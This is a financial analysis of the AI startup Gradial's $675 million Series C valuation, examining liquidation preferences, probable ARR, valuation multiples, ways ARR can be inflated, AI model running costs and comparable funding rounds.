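The table assumes that the Series B investors bought 10% of the company, that Gradial has issued no other shares since, and that the seed and Series A investors paid so little per share that they would convert. In a sale at 70% below the June valuation, the Series C investors would get all their money back, but everyone in the last row would get 82% less than the June price implied. An employee who might have valued a 0.1% stake at $675,000 would receive about $123,000, minus the cost of exercising any options. If the sale price were no more than the $118.4 million Gradial has raised in its announced rounds, the investors could take all of it.

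A preferred share is therefore worth more than a common share, but the valuation formula treats every share as if it were one of the newest preferred shares. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the resulting overvaluation from the legal filings of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In the final version of their paper, the reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. Almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction.

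If Gradial's valuation were inflated by the same 48%, its fair value would be about $456 million. The true gap is probably smaller. About 30% of the unicorns had given recent investors priority over all other shareholders, and 15% had guaranteed them a return if the company went public. If Gradial gave only the standard protection, its overvaluation may be closer to 5%, the smallest that Gornall and Strebulaev reported in 2017. At 5%, its fair value would be about $643 million.

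A company can also get a higher valuation by offering investors better terms. In August 2008, SpaceX reported a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it had promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%. There is no sign that Gradial did anything similar, but an outsider can't rule it out without seeing the Series B and Series C contracts.

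### How much revenue does Gradial have?

Gradial said in June that its tenfold growth in ARR came "off of a substantial enterprise base". The only hint of the amount is the phrase "Three years and tens of millions in revenue later" in Madrona's post on the round. That figure could be Gradial's annual revenue or its total revenue since 2023.

The two readings give closer answers than one might expect. If a company's ARR grows at a constant percentage rate from $5 million to $50 million over a year, it earns only about $19.5 million, because it was much smaller for most of that year. So if Gradial had earned $20 million in total by June 2026, most of it would have come from the previous twelve months, and its ARR would already have been close to $50 million. If Madrona meant annual revenue, ARR was probably at least $20 million, though it could be lower if Madrona was speaking loosely or if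 much of the revenue came from one-off projects.

Earlier announcements suggest that Gradial started with very little revenue. In March 2025, it reported that revenue had grown 30-fold in 2024 and predicted growth of more than 200% in the first quarter of 2025. For example, a company whose annual revenue rises from $50,000 to $1.5 million has grown 30-fold. Gradial had 20 employees and several six-figure customers at the time, which would fit annual recurring revenue of one or a few million dollars.

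The table shows what three possible levels of ARR in June 2026 would mean. The last two columns assume steady tenfold growth over the year.

| Assumed ARR | Valuation divided by ARR | ARR a year earlier | Revenue over the year | Valuation divided by that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 34 | Under $2 million | $7.8 million | 86 |
| $50 million | 13.5 | Under $5 million | $19.5 million | 35 |
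| $90 million | 7.5 | Under $9 million | $35.2 million | 19 |

The $90 million case looks unlikely because Gradial would have needed ARR of nearly $9 million in June 2025, three months after it had 20 employees. ARR between $20 million and $50 million fits the evidence better, which means investors probably paid between 13.5 and 34 times ARR.

### Is that expensive?

A $675 million valuation is normal for an AI company in a funding round and very high by almost any other measure. *AI Valuation Multiples 2026* (Ansari, 2026) gives figures for both funding rounds and sales of whole companies. Ansari's firm, Aventis Advisors, is paid to help owners sell technology companies. SEG's *Public SaaS Companies* (2026) tracks 107 listed companies that sell subscription software to businesses. Multiples.vc's *Public Software Valuation Multiples* (2026) groups listed companies by product, and ScaleXP's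 *SaaS Valuation Multiples 2026* (2026) quotes October figures from the investment firm Meritech.

| Companies | Median multiple | Multiple of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 AI companies, mostly in funding rounds | 24.2 | One year's revenue | Ansari |
| Private AI companies sold outright, 2015–2025 | 7.4 | One year's revenue | Ansari |
| All private software companies sold outright, 2015–2025 | 3.4 | One year's revenue | Ansari |
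| Ten most highly valued listed software companies | 21.7 | Estimated ARR | ScaleXP |
| Listed software companies growing by more than 30% a year | 12.7 | Past year's revenue | SEG |
| All listed software companies in the index | 4.1 | Past year's revenue | SEG |
| Listed content management companies | 2.6 | Next year's expected revenue | Multiples.vc |
| Listed sales and marketing automation companies | 1.4 | Next year's expected revenue | Multiples.vc |

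The most relevant difference for Gradial is between the multiple of 24.2 times revenue in funding rounds and 7.4 times in sales of whole companies. Part of the gap comes from the choice of companies, since the 33 in funding rounds include famous successes such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor who buys a small stake with a liquidation preference can also pay more per share than someone who buys the whole company without one. At 7.4 times revenue, Gradial would need about $91 million in revenue to sell for $675 million. This is only a rough benchmark, because Ansari found just 22 sales with a published multiple, and the latest was in 2024.

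Measured against the past year's revenue, Gradial's multiple would be about 35, compared with 12.7 for fast-growing listed companies. Its multiple of 13.5 is based on $50 million of ARR, so it isn't directly comparable with theirs. But Gradial's ARR grew by more than 900%, whereas the fastest-growing company in SEG's index, the computing provider CoreWeave, grew by 115%. The listed companies' multiples also exclude their cash. Subtracting Gradial's new $65 million from its valuation would lower its multiples by about a tenth.

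Gradial's valuation nearly doubled while multiples for listed software companies were falling. SEG found that the median dropped from 5.1 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3.3 in the second quarter of 2026. Private investors were putting their money into AI instead. In Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which is based on startups that use Carta to track their shareholders, AI companies received more than 60% of all venture capital in the first quarter. Even among subscription software companies, 83% of the money went to AI startups. Gradial calls itself an AI company, but many of the products it competes with belong to the categories at the bottom of the table.

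### What could the growth figure hide?

If ARR grew more than tenfold in twelve months, over 90% of it was less than a year old. Most of that revenue probably hadn't come up for an annual renewal, so even Gradial couldn't know how much would recur. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* observes that very young AI companies can show steep revenue curves because customers adopt their products quickly. Those customers may also leave quickly.

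Companies usually calculate ARR by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by 12, according to The Information. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites six venture capitalists who said founders also count pilots, one-time deals and contracts the customer hasn't started using. One founder claimed $325,000 of ARR from a two-week pilot because the customer was expected to keep paying. If a bank paid Gradial $50,000 for a 90-day pilot, annualising the payment would add about $200,000 to ARR, even though the bank had not promised to pay anything after the pilot.

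Contracts that start small cause a similar problem. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $200,000 in the first year and $1 million in the third, as more of its teams adopt the software. A startup could report the $1 million today as "contracted ARR". In April, Scott Stevenson, who founded the AI company Spellbook, called this measure "a huge scam in AI startups" (lesbarclays, 2026, *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*). Garfinkle writes that 80–90% of signed contract value typically turned into ARR in the older software business. Some AI contracts let the customer cancel after a few months for any reason, so the share may now be lower.

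One-off work is a particular risk for Gradial because the company moves websites from one CMS to another. A customer that pays $1 million for a year of migration work may not need it again. Palazzolo reports in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* that some AI startups include consulting fees in ARR even though those fees don't recur.

Sales through partners can also inflate revenue. If an agency sold a Gradial subscription for $500,000 and kept $100,000, Gradial could report either $500,000 or $400,000 in revenue. The difference can be very large. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, about $20 billion less than people had thought. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, explains that the earlier figure of $68 billion included the gross revenue of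 OpenAI's partners and the new one didn't.

Gradial hasn't said how it calculates ARR, though there is no evidence that it does so improperly. The definition affects the growth rate as well as the total. If ARR rose from $2 million to $20 million, and $5 million of the $20 million came from pilots, growth without the pilots would be 7.5-fold rather than tenfold, which is still exceptional.

### What do the agents cost to run?

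Two companies with the same revenue can be worth very different amounts if one spends much more to serve its customers. Adding a user to ordinary software costs little, but Gradial has to pay for AI models every time an agent reads a ticket, builds a page or checks it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Development Corporate, a consultancy, puts it at 25–50% for AI companies and above 80% for ordinary subscription software. The consultancy is strongly sceptical of AI valuations, so its range for AI companies may be too low.

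At $50 million of ARR, Gradial would have $40 million a year to spend on staff, sales and development if its gross margin were 80%, and $20 million if it were 40%. The $675 million valuation would be about 17 times gross profit in the first case and 34 times in the second.

Gradial hasn't published its margin, but it depends on how much the models cost to run for each change. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year and makes 20,000 changes to its website, the number T-Mobile makes. Gradial would receive $25 per change. If the models cost $1 per change, they would take 4% of the revenue, and if they cost $10, they would take 40%. Correcting a phone number should cost very little, but a new page that needs several attempts, or an hour-long run of CX Optimizer, will cost more.

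Gradial gives routine work to cheap models, which should help its margins. It also buys from three model developers, so it can move some work elsewhere if one raises its prices. Gradial's own pricing is a bigger uncertainty. If it charges a fixed fee, it bears the cost when customers use the agents more than expected. If it charges by use, its revenue rises and falls with the amount customers publish, and multiplying one busy month by 12 would overstate annual revenue.

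### How does the round compare with others?

Gradial's Series C was small for an AI company. It raised $65 million, while Ansari puts the median Series C for AI startups at $75 million in 2025 and $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its valuation before the new money was $610 million, or $675 million if the reported $675 million excludes the new money. Ansari's median for that measure is $994 million, averaged over the three years to 2025. Investors paid a lot for Gradial's revenue, but they didn't value it as one of the leading AI companies at its stage.

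The closest comparison is Profound, the GEO company whose figures Gradial has cited. In September 2026 it raised $180 million at a $1.8 billion valuation, according to *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins led the round. Both companies sold about a tenth of their equity and nearly doubled their valuations within months, in Profound's case since February. Profound was founded in 2024 and has raised more than $335 million, almost three times as much as Gradial.

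Profound mainly measures how brands appear in AI answers, while Gradial can also publish changes to a customer's website. Yet investors valued Profound at 2.7 times as much. Perhaps Profound has more revenue, or can sell to many more companies because its product doesn't need access to a customer's CMS. Without revenue figures for both companies, we can't conclude that Gradial was cheap. But the comparison does suggest that two of the most sought-after investors think AI visibility, a market Gradial entered in March, can be a large business.

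A third company, AirOps, sells software for creating content that AI systems will find. It raised $40 million in November 2025 in a round led by Greylock, according to Everything-PR's *AirOps* (2026). Gradial raised its $35 million Series B a month later, so it was one of several companies raising similar amounts for related products.

### What has to happen for the price to make sense?

For Insight Partners to triple its money in five years, Gradial would have to be worth about $2 billion, assuming it sells no more shares. If investors valued Gradial like the median company in SEG's index, at 4.1 times revenue, it would need nearly $500 million in annual revenue. If they valued it like the index's fast-growing companies, it would need about $160 million and would still have to be growing by more than 30% a year at that point. Starting from $50 million in annual revenue, Gradial would have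 to grow by an average of 58% a year to reach the higher target or 26% to reach the lower one. Starting from $20 million, it would have to grow by 90% or 51% a year.

These rates are demanding for most companies but low for one that has just grown tenfold. If Gradial's ARR tripled from $50 million to $150 million by June 2027, the $675 million valuation would be only 4.5 times that ARR. There is also plenty of work for the agents to take over. In 2025, Gradial said it was turning a market for manual business services worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" into software. If companies pay for the agents out of their agency budgets, Gradial's revenue could grow far beyond what those companies now spend on marketing software.

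Madrona, an early investor in both Gradial and Smartsheet, writes that it won't be surprised if Gradial does better than Smartsheet, which reached more than $1 billion in annual revenue and a value of $8 billion. That value is nearly 12 times Gradial's June valuation. Madrona gains if other investors believe this could happen. Smartsheet's value was at most eight times its revenue, so Gradial would have to match that revenue and couldn't rely on a high multiple.

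One argument against the price is that multiples fall quickly once growth stops. Aspiring for Intelligence's *What's Happening in the Private AI Tech Markets?* gives the example of PagerDuty, a listed company whose software alerts staff to technical failures. It had about $500 million of ARR but no growth, and the stock market valued it at $1 billion, or twice its ARR. If Gradial stopped growing at $50 million of ARR and a buyer paid the same multiple, the price would be $100 million. That is less than investors have put in, so under standard terms the founders and employees could get nothing.

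Gradial has named only a handful of customers, and losing one or two large ones could hurt its growth. Some may get a similar agent free from Adobe. The low multiples of listed marketing software companies are also a warning. Multiples.vc attributes the low valuations of sales software companies partly to the fear that AI will replace their products. If that fear is right, Gradial may win customers from those companies, but it could also lose customers to the next AI product that does the same job for less.

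### Did the autumn fall in AI shares affect private funding?

Gradial raised its money in a strong market. Investors put a record $85.7 billion into the deals Cooley tracked in the second quarter of 2026, and 83.6% of the rounds were at a higher price than the company's previous round, down slightly from 86.6% in the first quarter.

AI shares then fell in the autumn. On October 8, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, the Nasdaq lost 1.25%, Oracle 5.5% and CoreWeave 8%. Larger falls followed in November. Investors in a company like Gradial hope eventually to sell their shares on the stock market or to a listed company, so lower share prices should reduce what they will pay. But private rounds take weeks or months to negotiate, and the fourth quarter isn't over, so any effect on private software funding is not yet visible in the published totals.

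The largest AI companies were still raising money in late November. Dominguez (2026), in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs*, reports a $1.75 billion round for Sierra, which makes customer service agents. Sierra may have agreed its price before the worst of the fall, and its round is weak evidence about smaller companies. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026) shows how concentrated funding had become even before the autumn. A megadeal is usually a round of at least $100 million, so Gradial's $65 million was part of the other 12.5%. Funding for companies of its size could almost disappear without changing the total much.

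Gradial can probably wait for a better market. Assuming each of its 100 employees costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the $65 million would pay them for about two and a half years without any revenue. If Gradial doubled its staff, the money would last about 16 months. Customers' payments and any money left from the Series B would extend that, while the cost of AI models would shorten it.

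The $675 million figure becomes less reliable as it ages, though. The Next Web cites prices from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2026 sold at no discount to that round's price, and those from 2025 sold at a median discount of 4.7%. The discount was 54.1% for companies that last raised in 2022 and 59.1% for those from 2021. The Next Web attributes the difference purely to the age of the last round, but companies that are doing well tend to raise again, so the older groups probably contain more that couldn't. A 54.1% discount would value Gradial at about $310 million.
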